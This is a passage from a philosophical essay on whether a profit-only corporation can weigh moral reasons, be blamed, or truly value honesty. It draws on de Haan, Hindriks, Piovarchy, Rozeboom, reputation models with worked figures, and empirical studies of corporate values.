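Founders who want a company to pursue aims other than profit can write them into its charter or set up a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that Delaware introduced in 2013. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) explains that such a corporation's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. *Drakes Landing* was the first written decision on these directors' duties when they sell control. It concerned MPower, which lends to international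 students. MPower's directors had approved a rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to 85%. The court held that the directors did not have to seek only the best price for stockholders.

If the valve firm were a public benefit corporation, its directors could openly repair the valve for the neighbours' sake, but it is less clear that anyone could make them. The statute protects a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment might have approved it. Stockholders generally need 2% of the shares to sue over the balancing duty, so the woman with 0.1% could not sue alone.

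### Can a means become the end?

Profit could be a means to other ends for every shareholder and still be what the firm pursues for its own sake. Similarly, the engineer who built the robot that keeps cylinders upright had some further purpose, although the robot has none.

You can test this by asking what happens when profit stops serving the purpose people had for it. If a sole owner drinks from the river, she can call the plant manager and order the repair. Seeking profit is then only her standing instruction to the firm, which she can withdraw when it begins to hurt her. If she has sold most of her shares and the firm carries on as before, profit has become the firm's final end, whatever she wanted when she founded it.

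John Stuart Mill thought something similar happens to people, who first want money for what it buys and then come to want it for itself. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials can follow rules for so long that following them becomes an end in itself. But a firm can come to pursue profit for its own sake even if no person involved does. A saver wants a pension and leaves the choice of shares to a fund. The fund's manager wants a bonus that depends on returns, and the directors want to keep their jobs and believe the law requires them to maximise profit. Each of them treats profit as a means to something else, yet nobody is in a position to ask whether the saver would prefer a clean river to higher returns.

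So this view is probably right about people and only sometimes right about firms. It fits Hobby Lobby, whose owners could direct the company toward what they cared about, much better than it fits a company with a million scattered shareholders. Even where profit has become a firm's final end, it doesn't follow that the firm values profit, any more than the robot values upright cylinders.

Some founders try to prevent this by appointing people to guard the company's mission, with power to overrule its investors. Fried (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reports that before the AI company Anthropic did this, only the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had tried guardians who also choose their own successors. Fried considers that experiment a failure because the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. (He has been an expert witness in an arbitration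 connected with one of the disputes.) One failure is weak evidence, but it shows that guardians who answer to nobody can harm the mission they were appointed to protect. Anthropic has a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of its investors remove the guardians. This guards against that danger, but the mission then depends on the investors' willingness to keep it.

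## Whether a profit-only rule can make a firm unable to weigh moral reasons

People who think the valve firm is amoral and people who think it is a moral agent can agree about everything it does but disagree about whether it is able to give weight to its neighbours' safety. If it is able to and doesn't, it resembles the swindler, but if its rule has left it unable to, it is more like the robot that keeps cylinders upright.

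### A ban on moral questions

Even the main defenders of corporate moral agency accept that a group's constitution could keep moral questions off its agenda. Pettit pointed out in 2007 that the members could always change such a constitution, although the restriction might make that difficult.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit expected such bans to be rare. They thought society would be making a serious design mistake if it allowed any, so they proposed that the law let groups incorporate only if they have procedures for considering moral questions.

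De Haan supports such a law but doesn't think it answers a determined sceptic. A firm may benefit from banning the consideration of moral reasons, so such bans may not stay rare. If directors record in the minutes that a risk is wrong, for example, the neighbours' lawyers could use the minutes against the firm. A check at incorporation would also miss firms that reorganise later, and some countries may never pass the law.

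The law might have little effect on a profit-only firm anyway, because its board could pass moral resolutions without changing how it ranks its options. A useful law would have to ensure that the firm's moral judgements can affect its decisions.

### Unable or only unlikely?

Hindriks (2018), in *Collective Agency*, argues that a group is a moral agent only if it has a normative perspective that its members support. He uses "normative perspective" to mean a set of policies, in Bratman's sense, such as safety rules or environmental standards, that regularly bring moral considerations into the group's decisions. The members must accept these policies and tend to apply them, so a code of ethics that everyone ignores doesn't count.

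Hindriks argues that a group that bars moral contributions is like a prudentially rational psychopath, who looks after his own interests sensibly but has no concern for anyone else's. He thinks a group can end up much the same way without a ban. When a firm concentrates on profit and faces strong competition, other values can crowd out moral ones. An engineer may still mention the neighbours now and then, but speaking up puts her at a disadvantage, and most of her colleagues learn to talk about money instead.

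De Haan replies that Hindriks has confused having an ability with using it. He imagines a law firm that never settles a case. Refusing to settle is part of its image, and every lawyer there is disposed to refuse. But the firm is still able to settle, because its lawyers are able to do everything a settlement requires. Similarly, a company whose staff seldom raise moral concerns may still be able to weigh them, which is why people can blame it for not doing so.

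He also argues that a group doesn't need moral policies to understand moral reasons, because otherwise it could never adopt its first moral policy. Suppose a new company has rules for holding meetings but no moral policies. A member proposes that its products shouldn't harm the environment, and the others agree. The company has grasped a moral reason without already having a policy about it.

De Haan's hardest case is an investment firm where everyone is extremely greedy and anyone who raises a moral objection faces demotion or dismissal, which looks like an unwritten ban. De Haan thinks the firm can still weigh moral reasons because the other members could listen to the objection and not punish the speaker. He thinks a written ban is different because the obstacle is then the firm's structure, not just its members' behavior.

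That distinction is less clear than it seems, since members can also repeal a written ban. If their ability to stop punishing people counts, it's unclear why their ability to vote for a repeal doesn't. The best reply is probably that being able to acquire an ability isn't the same as having it. Someone who knows Finnish but is too shy to use it can speak it, while someone who could learn Finnish can't speak it yet. The greedy investment firm is like the shy speaker, and a firm that must first amend its charter is like the learner.

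A profit-only firm can weigh moral reasons if its directors can set the profit-only rule aside at any meeting, but not while its charter makes the rule binding.

### How a firm can lose moral competence

De Haan calls the ability in question moral competence. A group has it if it has the general ability to do all of the following:

- **Grasp** moral reasons that might bear on its actions.
- **Connect** those reasons with the evidence available to it.
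- **Control** its goals and actions in light of what it has understood.

A general ability is one that an agent can use successfully in a wide range of circumstances. A tennis player miles from the nearest court can't serve, but she still has the general ability to serve. A group's abilities depend on the abilities its members can use as members. An accountant's understanding of pollution doesn't add to the firm's abilities if her position gives her no way to pass it on.

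A ban on moral questions stops a firm from grasping moral reasons. A reorganisation can separate the people who have the evidence from the people who make the judgements. A firm can also lose control of its actions by giving moral questions to a department with no authority. De Haan gives the example of an intelligence agency that wants to gather as much information as possible but sets up a powerless unit to think about privacy.

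A profit-only rule mainly threatens a firm's control over whether it acts on moral reasons. The firm still has a reason to keep good evidence about harms that would cost it money, because it can't work out its expected liability without knowing, for example, how likely a leak is.

The mining company Rio Tinto is a real example of a firm that failed to use evidence. On 24 May 2020 it blasted two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to expand an iron ore mine. People had occupied the shelters for 46,000 years, and the site is sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. In *Are Corporations Like Psychopaths?*, Schwenkenbecher (2024) uses the records of a parliamentary inquiry to explain how this happened. The company obtained legal permission before a detailed survey in 2014 established how important the shelters were, and it had no procedure for reconsidering the plan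 afterwards. The heritage unit knew about the survey but had no clear way to take its concerns to senior executives in London. Shortly before the blast, heritage staff asked for the loading of explosives to stop, but workers then loaded more holes.

Schwenkenbecher argues that this breakdown doesn't reduce the company's blame, because the company caused it and could have avoided it. By de Haan's standard, Rio Tinto probably kept its moral competence, since a request to stop reached the company and someone could have acted on it. The case is poor evidence about profit-only firms because the blast hurt profits. The company had to abandon the planned expansion and lost millions of dollars in revenue.

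### Blame after the event

If a firm has really lost its moral competence, most accounts of blame imply that nobody can blame it for what it does in that state. De Haan worries that a firm could then escape blame by disabling itself, so he traces the blame back to an earlier decision. He imagines a man who hypnotises himself to make himself rob a bank. During the robbery, the man also shoots and kills a teller, which he had not planned. The police can't usefully reason with him while he is hypnotised, but once he comes round, people can blame him for both the robbery and the killing because he put himself in that state.

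Suppose the valve firm bans moral questions in March, the valve bursts in June, and new owners lift the ban the following year. De Haan thinks the firm wasn't open to blame in June but is once the ban is lifted. Like Donaldson, he thinks a corporation has a duty to maintain its moral faculties, and the firm broke that duty in March. If it had instead lost its moral competence through a careless reorganisation, it would have been negligent and might deserve less blame, but it would still have to answer for the spill. De Haan adds that a firm, unlike a person, can't permanently destroy its own moral competence, because people can always change its constitution.

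Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, objects that tracing blames the firm for the wrong act. The neighbours are angry with the firm for poisoning the river, not for neglecting its charter in March. Tracing also seems to allow too much blame, since someone who tries heroin once, knowing that it is addictive, isn't fully to blame for every wrong he later commits as an addict. De Haan could reply that a board can foresee harm of roughly this kind when it bans moral questions at a dangerous plant, though that reply gets weaker as the years pass.

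Incentives are also a problem, because a firm that never recovers its competence never becomes blameworthy. A firm that expects blame to cost it money therefore has a reason not to recover it. De Haan points out that outsiders can force a change, but he leaves open who should do this.

One could also object that the reformed firm isn't the one that did the harm. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, argues that some groups have a constitutive aim, which they must pursue to be the kind of group they are, much as a chess player must aim at checkmate. He thinks that if the members replace such an aim because of their own moral duties, they stage something like a coup and create a new agent. If so, the reformed valve firm would be no more to blame for the spill than an unrelated firm.

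A firm that gives up its profit-only rule seems to remain the same firm, just as a ruthless man who has a change of heart still has to answer to his old victims. Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, observes that groups regularly review their aims, and that the University of Oxford is still the same institution as in 1478, although its members and much of its character have changed. A vote to amend the charter is as much an act of the firm as a vote to buy a new plant, as long as the shareholders and directors follow the firm's procedures.

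### A firm that was profit-only from the start

Tracing doesn't work if the firm never had any moral competence. Suppose a founder writes the profit-only rule into the valve firm's charter and makes it binding on every later board. Then there is no earlier moment at which the firm disabled itself. De Haan compares such a firm to a child, whose bad behaviour people don't hold against the adult she becomes. He thinks the people who designed the firm are responsible for what it does.

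A company might try to avoid blame for a plant by setting up a subsidiary with a binding profit-only charter and transferring the plant to it. The subsidiary might be amoral, but the parent company could still be to blame for what the subsidiary does, because the parent designed it that way.

It works less well if the founder has been dead for forty years. De Haan replies that ordinary wrongdoers also die before anyone can hold them to account. He adds that the firm's present members may be to blame for failing to turn it into a moral agent, even if they aren't to blame for what it did at first. But the founder may never have imagined this plant or this river, and a shareholder with a few hundred votes may have had no real chance to change the charter, so some of the blame could still fall on no one.

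The result is also odd from the neighbours' point of view. Two firms could run identical plants, know the same facts and cause identical spills, but one banned moral questions last year and the other has banned them since it was founded. The first firm's neighbours could blame it after a reform, but the second firm's neighbours never could.

Piovarchy avoids this result by denying that blame requires moral competence. He imagines ACME Co., whose constitution prevents it from counting harm to the environment as a reason against anything. ACME cuts down part of the Amazon rainforest, pollutes the groundwater and bribes officials. Piovarchy thinks a local villager could properly blame ACME even after learning that it could not have done otherwise. He contrasts ACME with Wonka Co., which poisons a river because it doesn't know that its waste is dangerous and has no reason to check. ACME knows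 about the harm and goes ahead, which expresses a judgement that the harm is no reason to stop. Piovarchy thinks that judgement is enough to make ACME blameworthy.

Like ACME, the valve firm has an estimate of the harm, 200 million, and acts as if most of it didn't matter. But leaving something out of a calculation isn't always a judgement that it doesn't matter. If the robot had a camera, it might record a child's hand under a falling cylinder, but it wouldn't be judging that the hand was unimportant. Piovarchy's argument therefore works only if the firm makes judgements about reasons, which the second view denies. If firms do make such judgements, he has a good case that blame doesn't depend on when the ban began.

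### The comparison with psychopaths

In *The Corporation* (2004), the legal scholar Joel Bakan compared the modern business corporation to a psychopath because the law allows it to pursue profit single-mindedly. Directors have more freedom than the comparison suggests, but it seems to fit a strictly profit-only firm. If it does, what it implies about the firm's responsibility depends on whether human psychopaths are responsible for what they do, and philosophers disagree about that.

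Neil Levy argues against holding psychopaths responsible. They feel no real guilt and no apparent sympathy for their victims, and many philosophers think that people need such feelings to recognise moral reasons. Gary Watson also thinks that psychopaths have an excuse. He suggests that their inability to scrutinise their own values causes both their moral failings and their imprudence. Schwenkenbecher doesn't think that corporations typically have this inability, but a firm whose rule gives it no ground for questioning profit is in a similar position.

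Matthew Talbert disagrees, and Piovarchy's argument about ACME builds on his. Even if a psychopath doesn't understand what it is for another person to matter morally, he understands that stabbing someone will hurt them, and he can judge that their pain is no reason to stop. Talbert thinks this judgement is enough to make blame appropriate.

David Shoemaker takes a middle position. He describes people with psychopathy, dementia or severe depression as marginal agents, whom we can hold responsible in some ways but not in others. For instance, you can judge that a man is cruel and cut off contact with him without expecting him to justify himself.

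Altner applies this distinction to groups. He describes a "one-dimensional valuer", a group that always puts its main aim first when that aim conflicts with morality. It is slightly less extreme than the profit-only firm, which ranks two equally profitable options equally even if one of them poisons a river. The one-dimensional valuer can choose the clean option. Altner concludes that such a group is exempt from full accountability, though people can still judge its character. The river's neighbours could call the group callous, but it would be unfair to demand goodwill from it.

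Altner thinks that trying to maximise something pushes a company towards being unable to weigh moral reasons. An oil company that simply wants to make a profit can drill in a desert and leave a fragile site off the coast of Brazil alone. A company that wants to make as much profit as possible will drill in both places if both pay. But a policy of always putting profit first doesn't show that a company is unable to do anything else, just as a law firm's policy of never settling doesn't show that it is unable to settle. To show this, Altner needs his claim that a company would stop being itself if it changed its aim.

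The comparison with psychopaths is also misleading, partly because real psychopaths are often bad at looking after themselves. Levy describes them as committing crimes when they are very likely to get caught and gambling away a large haul for the chance of a small gain. The valve firm, by contrast, calmly compares 10 million with 6 million. It is closer to the ruthless, calculating psychopath of popular culture than to the people Levy and Watson have in mind, so their arguments don't easily apply to it.

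A more important difference is that a firm's members understand morality. The valve firm's engineers, fitters and clerks know why it is wrong to poison people and could say so, whereas a psychopath has nobody inside his head who knows why cruelty is wrong. Their knowledge isn't enough to make the firm a moral agent. *The collective fallacy* argues that a group of moral agents needn't itself be one, and a binding profit-only rule is one way a group could fail to be. But the firm only needs a way to use the understanding its members already have.

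Members can sometimes get an organization to weigh moral reasons without a formal procedure. In 2015 the University of Western Australia agreed to host a research centre under the economist Bjørn Lomborg. Schwenkenbecher describes how angry academics protested until the vice-chancellor cancelled it. The university could treat their objections as reasons. If the valve firm's staff protested about the valve, they would affect the firm's decision only through the expected cost of a strike or of people leaving.

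Finally, psychopaths don't choose their condition and can't vote to end it, as a firm might. Schwenkenbecher therefore rejects the idea that a firm with psychopathic traits is less responsible, at least if it could have prevented or repaired them. This view is stricter than de Haan's because it lets the neighbours blame the firm on the day of the spill, without waiting for a reform. Hormio also refuses to demand less of corporations than of people. Without claiming that corporations are moral agents, she argues that they can be fully responsible because their actions express moral positions, such as that fast deliveries matter more than protecting warehouse workers' backs.

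### When competition is an excuse

Hindriks thinks that competition can make a firm's moral policies ineffective, and that the firm is then not a moral agent. De Haan thinks competition can only excuse a firm, not exempt it. An excuse removes blame for a particular act, while an exemption removes blame for everything the agent does, at least for a time. The philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that when people exempt someone, they stop resenting him and start to think about how to manage or treat him.

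De Haan takes an example from the political theorist Iris Young. Small clothing suppliers often have to keep wages very low to stay in business, and some of them may not be to blame for the conditions in their factories. Suppose a supplier is paid 100 for an order and spends 97 filling it, half of that on wages. A 10% pay rise would cost it about 5 and turn its profit of 3 into a loss of about 2. The owner can understand why her workers deserve more and still be unable to raise their pay.

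You could test this excuse by easing the competitive pressure. If the buyer offers 105 for the next order, the supplier can afford the pay rise and still make a profit of about 3. A sincere owner will raise wages, but a profit-only firm will keep the extra 5 unless higher pay would earn it more. Keeping the money would show that competition wasn't the reason for the firm's conduct, but not whether the firm is unable to care about wages or just unwilling to.

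The excuse is also weaker if the firm helps create the pressure. Hormio imagines an online retailer called Atlantis, which obeys the law but spends millions on lobbying against a higher minimum wage and wider duties to its workers. Atlantis can't convincingly complain that its rivals' low standards leave it no choice, since the laws it opposes would bind its rivals too.

### What to look for in a firm's procedures

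Someone who wanted to know whether a particular firm could weigh moral reasons would need to find out:

- whether an employee or director can put a moral objection on the agenda without presenting it as a financial one
- whether news of a danger reaches the people who can do something about it
- whether managers can act on a moral judgement that the board has accepted, even if doing so loses money
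- who can suspend or amend the profit rule, and how large a majority they need
- who introduced the rule, and whether the firm was morally competent before that

The answers may be a matter of degree. Suppose an engineer's warning has to pass through four managers before it reaches the board, and each has a 50% chance of passing it on. The warning will reach the board only about 6% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, it will get there about 66% of the time.

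These figures still wouldn't be enough for de Haan, because he would want to know why the warnings stop. If the managers could pass them on but don't because they are worried about their bonuses, the firm has the ability to weigh moral reasons and isn't using it. If the reporting system accepts only cost estimates and the managers have no other way to reach the board, the firm may lack that ability. An outsider who knew only how rarely warnings reached the board couldn't tell the two firms apart.

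A firm's record can also be misleading about what it is able to do. A hundred unrepaired valves don't prove that a firm can't put safety first, just as a hundred trials don't prove that the law firm can't settle. If the board had approved a few repairs at a loss, for the neighbours' sake, that would be much better evidence that the firm can put safety first, although it would also show that the firm wasn't strictly profit-only at the time.

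## Whether values adopted because they pay are values

Many companies say that they are honest, and many add that honesty is good business. *Do Good Ethics Ensure Good Profits?* (Business and Society Review, 1989) argues that the prospect of higher profits is the wrong reason for a business to behave ethically, and that an ethical business would accept lower profits without regret.

A commitment to honesty is a doubtful case of valuing it if the commitment depends on the payoff. Knowing that honesty pays doesn't raise the same doubt, because a shopkeeper can know this and still be honest for other reasons. People do say that they value things as means, as a builder values her van, but hardly anyone would say that a man values honesty if he would start lying as soon as lying paid better. While honesty pays, he behaves just like someone who does value it, and a firm with the same kind of commitment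 behaves just like a firm that values honesty.

### What a good name is worth

Suppose a firm earns 10 a year as long as its customers trust it, and counts money a year from now as worth 0.9 of money today. In today's money, its profits from next year onwards are worth

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90

One day the firm gets a chance to sell untested seals as tested ones, which would bring in an extra gain of *G* this year. If customers find out, they all leave for good and the firm loses the 90. If the chance of discovery is *p*, a profit-only firm will cheat when

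*G* > *p* × 90

If discovery is certain, cheating pays only when the gain is above 90. The threshold falls to 45 with a 50% chance of discovery and to 9 with a 10% chance, which is less than one year's profit. The thresholds stay the same if the opportunity to cheat recurs every year.

The gains needed to make the firm cheat are smaller if it is impatient or has little business ahead of it. At a discount factor of 0.8, later profits are worth only 40, so with a 50% chance of discovery the firm would cheat for any gain above 20. At a discount factor of 0.9 but with only three more years of business, it would cheat for any gain above about 12.

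A profit-only firm can therefore have a spotless record for decades without being honest. The record is still useful to customers, because it shows that the firm has not yet had a chance to cheat that was large enough or secret enough to take.

The people in charge may also leave before the damage arrives. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, addresses this by treating the firm as a name that outlives whoever runs it. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains that each short-lived employer in a series then has a stake in keeping the name good. An owner who retires at the end of the year can sell a trusted firm for the value of its future profits, but nobody will pay much for one that its customers have deserted. A salaried manager with no shares doesn't have that stake, so he may cheat for much less than 45 if he gets a bonus for it.

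### Why profit might favour more than calculation

Customers can make the same calculation. Suppose a customer is considering a contract under which the firm could gain 20 by cheating, with a 10% chance of discovery. The threshold is 9, so a profit-only firm would cheat. A customer who realises this will give the contract to a firm that everyone knows would turn down the 20. The profit-only firm loses the business because it can't make a believable promise.

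The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions solve this problem for people. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating is a safe partner even when nobody could catch her, so she gets opportunities that a calculating person doesn't. The argument requires that other people can recognise her honesty at least some of the time, and that cheats find it hard to fake. It also requires that her guilt stop her from cheating when she would gain by it, because she would have no advantage if she were honest only when honesty benefited her.

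In *Challenging the Egoistic Paradigm*, Bowie (1991) recommends Frank's model and similarly argues that managers who consciously try to maximise profits are likely to fail, and that committed altruism is more likely to raise profits. He suggests that a firm's primary purpose should be to provide meaningful work for its employees.

In *How Profit-Oriented Motivation Can Impair Innovation and Growth*, Hecker (2022) traces this "profit-seeking paradox" to John Stuart Mill's observation that people find happiness by aiming at something other than happiness. Employees may work harder when their work seems worth doing, and customers may prefer a company that concentrates on serving them.

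Hecker's claim that recent research has proved Bowie right is too strong. In one set of laboratory experiments from 2018, managers who liked to spend money on social causes could motivate employees enough to cover the cost. A 2019 study of large US firms found better financial results where middle managers shared a clear sense of the company's purpose, but managers may find it easier to believe in a company's purpose when the company is doing well. The historical examples are weaker still, partly because few people remember the idealists who went bankrupt. A friend of Werner von Siemens teased him for always aiming at the general benefit and always profiting that way, but Werner's brother William, who did well in the long run, lost money on technical projects that failed.

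A firm can also avoid the paradox in a way that a person can't. Someone who wants to be happy has to stop thinking about happiness, but a firm can divide the work. The board can think about profit, hire engineers who love engines, and leave them alone. The engineers then have the values, and the board uses those values for as long as they are profitable.

Kreps gives a reason for the firm itself to stick to a principle. A contract of employment can't cover everything that might happen, so employees have to trust the employer to deal fairly with the unforeseen, and they have to be able to tell afterwards whether it did. Kreps defines corporate culture as partly the principle the firm applies in such cases and partly the means of communicating it. Employees can easily check whether a firm has kept to "We never sack anyone for reporting a fault", but "We treat people who report faults in whatever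 way is best for the firm" is almost impossible to check and so does little to reassure them.

A simple principle will sometimes give an unprofitable answer, but employees will stop relying on it if the firm makes exceptions. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) describes making customer service a "value" as a commitment not to do the economic calculation at all. The paper also notes a disagreement about what such a value changes. Kreps sees culture as a reputation, which changes people's incentives but not their preferences, while the economist Geoffrey Hodgson thinks culture can change what people want. If Kreps is right, a gain larger than the reputation is worth will still tempt the firm to break its promises, but if Hodgson is right, people in the firm may keep them even then.

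### A founder who installs honesty for gain

Suppose a founder decides that an honest firm would earn more. She could tell her staff to be honest and have the board check each year whether honesty is still profitable. That firm would be honest only to the extent that the board found honesty profitable.

She could also hire people who hate lying, make the auditors independent of the board, and have the charter require the firm to tell customers about faults whatever it costs. Years later the firm gets a chance to gain 200 in complete secrecy and turns it down. The founder acted for profit, but the firm she built is no longer profit-only, because its rule gives weight to something other than profit. On Bratman's account, valuing something is having a policy of giving it weight in decisions, so the firm values honesty.

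Adopting values because they pay doesn't seem to prevent them from becoming real values. Rozeboom, in *Corporate Moral Credit*, points out that parents teach children to respect other people partly by threatening to punish them. If the children's respect stops depending on the threat, it is real respect. He says the same about companies that adopt decent procedures under threat of legal punishment, and the argument works just as well for companies that adopt them for gain.

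It may be harder to make the honesty last. A board that can repeal the policy at any meeting will be most tempted to do so when the 200 is on offer. *Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm* offers a model that can explain why corporate cultures are hard to change. Managers usually complain about this, but the founder needs it to keep the firm honest. Even so, a bidder who cares only about money could buy the firm and start hiring different people.

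Or the founder could keep profit as the only aim and let managers consider other values. In *Profit and Other Values*, van der Linden and Freeman (2017) argue that even profit maximisers have reasons to accept that managers may need to consider several values at once. They think that simply assuming profit maximisation doesn't explain how managers can do this while maximising a single value. They suggest that managers do it with the "thick" value concepts of ordinary language, such as "reckless" or "shoddy", which describe and evaluate a thing at the same time.

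An engineer who calls it reckless to leave a worn valve alone means that the valve is dangerous, that the firm knows this, and that it has no good excuse. She can make this judgment before anyone has estimated the cost of a spill. A firm that seeks only profit might welcome such judgments, since its cost estimates will sometimes miss things that turn out to be expensive.

But in the valve case the directors already have the estimates, 6 million against 10 million. If they agree that leaving the valve alone is reckless and do it anyway, they were using "reckless" only as a warning of possible costs. If they decide against it because it is reckless, they have given weight to something besides profit. So thick evaluation is a good account of how managers can think about several values when it is unclear what would be most profitable, which is most of the time, but it doesn't make those values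 more than means to profit.

### Taking the payoff away

The natural test of whether a firm values honesty is whether it would stay honest if honesty were no longer profitable. Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. If he would overcharge a child whose parents would never find out, he doesn't value fairness.

The reputation model shows what this test can detect. A second firm in the same business might treat cheating as a cost of 30 in itself, however customers respond. With a 50% chance of discovery, it would cheat only for a gain above 75.

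| Gain from cheating | Profit-only firm | Firm that also counts cheating as a cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Stays honest | Stays honest |
| 60 | Cheats | Stays honest |
| 90 | Cheats | Cheats |

The two firms behave differently only when the gain from cheating is between 45 and 75. One of them cares about honesty, but someone who saw both cheat for 90 might conclude that neither did. Most people's values would also give way if the gain were large enough.

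The test is also hard to carry out. Having outsiders watch a firm raises the chance of discovery, so a firm that knows about the test has a reason to pass it. Without observers, nobody learns the result unless a lawsuit brings out the internal documents decades later, as happened with DuPont.

In real life, other things usually change along with the payoff. In 2020 Salesforce, a software company, promised to double the number of Black employees in its leadership and to spend $100 million on Black-owned businesses and suppliers. Rozeboom uses the promise as an example of how people wonder about a company's motives. In 2025, after the US government had turned against diversity programmes, Salesforce dropped its diversity hiring targets from its annual report. The government had added a threat as well as weakening the reward, and people sometimes give in to threats over things they really care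 about, so Salesforce's change isn't clear evidence that it failed the test. A firm that would go bankrupt by keeping its word is in a similar position.

A safety rule may also survive for years after it stops being profitable because nobody has rewritten the manual, so its survival alone doesn't show that the corporation values safety.

Whether a firm values honesty may also depend on how long it would stay honest after honesty stopped paying. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), the philosopher Peter Railton described a "sophisticated hedonist", who cares about his friends for their own sake but would change his way of life if it stopped being good for him. Railton thought that such a person's commitments could be genuine. If so, a firm that would give up on honesty only after ten bad years may still value it, unlike a firm that would give it up immediately.

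### What companies advertise and what they do

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) conclude that the values companies proclaim appear irrelevant to their performance, but that companies tend to perform better when employees see their managers as having integrity. In 2011 they collected the values listed on the websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. About 70% advertised integrity. These companies were no more profitable than the rest and faced class-action lawsuits about as often, though their customers were more satisfied. An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011), reported that advertised values were uncorrelated with the values that employees, or even managers, shared.

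Guiso and colleagues measured integrity in practice using surveys of about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far their managers did what they said they would do and how honestly and ethically they ran the business. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived integrity was associated with increases of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and 0.09 standard deviations in profitability. Because contented employees might rate everything highly, Guiso and colleagues also controlled for ratings of the workplace's physical safety, and the correlation remained.

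The researchers don't claim that integrity caused the better results. The companies had applied for a place on a list of the best employers, so the sample probably leaves out the worst ones. Employees can also see that managers keep their word without knowing why they do. A firm that sought only profit would keep its word too, as long as it had little to gain by breaking it.

Guiso and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. They suggest that share prices are slow to reflect the value of integrity, so a chief executive who wants a high share price now will invest too little in it. If they are right, integrity weakens in many listed companies when the people in charge stop being rewarded for it, as one would expect if their commitment to it were instrumental.

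Later studies have looked at particular promises. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, asked companies whose chief executives had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had. Since boards normally approve major changes, Bebchuk and Tallarita infer that the executives didn't expect the statement to change much. A kinder reading is that the executives thought their companies already worked as the statement described. But Raghunandan and Rajgopal, in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour rules more often than other firms in their industries.

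Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 quietly dropped them from their reports. Announcing a target had improved a company's press coverage and environmental ratings, but missing it brought no detectable penalty from the press or investors. In terms of the reputation model, the companies got the benefit in advance and lost almost nothing by breaking their promises, so a profit-only firm would announce a target and make only the cuts that paid for themselves. It is more surprising that 61% met their targets. Some of these companies may have cared about emissions, although some targets were probably easy, and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020 anyway.

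### Credit for doing right

Rozeboom asks when a company deserves moral credit for doing the right thing. The answer depends mainly on the company's motives. He compares two people who help someone in need. Charity enjoys helping the way other people enjoy baking bread, while Carey cares about the person she is helping. Carey deserves more credit, because Charity does the right thing only when her hobby happens to match what the other person needs. If that person would rather be left alone, Charity will probably help anyway.

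Carey has what Rozeboom calls direct concern, meaning that the people she affects count in her thinking whether or not they matter to her other aims. A profit-only firm is even further from direct concern than Charity, whose hobby is helping people, because the firm lacks even that interest in helping.

Rozeboom argues that other companies can have direct concern through their procedures. For example, a dairy company developing a new cheese might investigate whether people can eat the usual amount as part of a healthy diet, whether the packaging encourages them to eat too much, and whether the farms that supply it pollute the water. It might also have a rule against seriously considering any plan that would significantly harm these people, unless the plan is needed to prevent comparable harm to others. The staff may follow the rule only because their pay depends on it, and the executives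 may have adopted it to save money. On Rozeboom's view, the company can still have direct concern even if nobody in it does.

The concern also has to be of an appropriate kind. The office company WeWork imposed a vegetarian policy on its employees, partly for their health, and Rozeboom thinks such paternalism earns little credit. Good procedures must also guide the action in question, not just exist on paper. To find out whether they did, you would ask which procedures led to the decision and which ones the company used to carry it out. The company may also want to make money from the cheese.

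One objection is that such concern is too fragile, because employees who are there for the money would hardly resist if the executives changed the rule. Rozeboom replies that the objection is about how the company would behave with different motives, whereas credit depends on the motives it has now. That seems right about a single act, since a man who helps you today deserves your thanks even if he becomes hard-hearted by next year.

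The argument is less convincing about the firm whose board reviews its honesty policy every January. The review is one of the procedures that keep the policy going, and in it the board considers only profit. Judged by Rozeboom's own questions, the firm's honesty comes at least partly from its concern with money. Trust, unlike credit, also depends on what the firm is expected to do in the future, so customers have good reason to care how easily the board could change its mind.

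Rozeboom illustrates the stakes with an imaginary paper manufacturer, Papyrus. Papyrus and several other companies once dumped waste in a city's river, and you ask them to share the cost of dredging it. Only Papyrus agrees, and it pays for everything, even when the work costs more than expected. If it did this only to improve its local reputation and recruit better staff, you might be somewhat grateful but would remain wary of relying on it. If its procedures showed direct concern for the people affected by the river, you could trust it more freely in future projects.

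Rozeboom accepts that there may be practical reasons to praise Papyrus in public even if it only wanted a better reputation. If the city refused to praise it because its motive was impure, the next company with the same motive would keep its money. Praise then works like a payment, just as blame works like a tax on a profit-only firm. The neighbours could sensibly thank the valve firm for repairing the valve when its liability was 101 million, but they should still watch whether the courts change that figure, because the firm's reason to make repairs depends on it.

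## Whether an agent without feelings can be blamed or wronged

When you blame a friend for forgetting to collect you from hospital, you usually want her to realise what she did and feel bad about it, not just refund your taxi fare and behave better in future. Most philosophers think that a firm, considered apart from its people, feels nothing. That could make it the wrong kind of thing to blame. It could also mean that nobody can wrong it, since it can't suffer.

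### Blame as a demand for guilt

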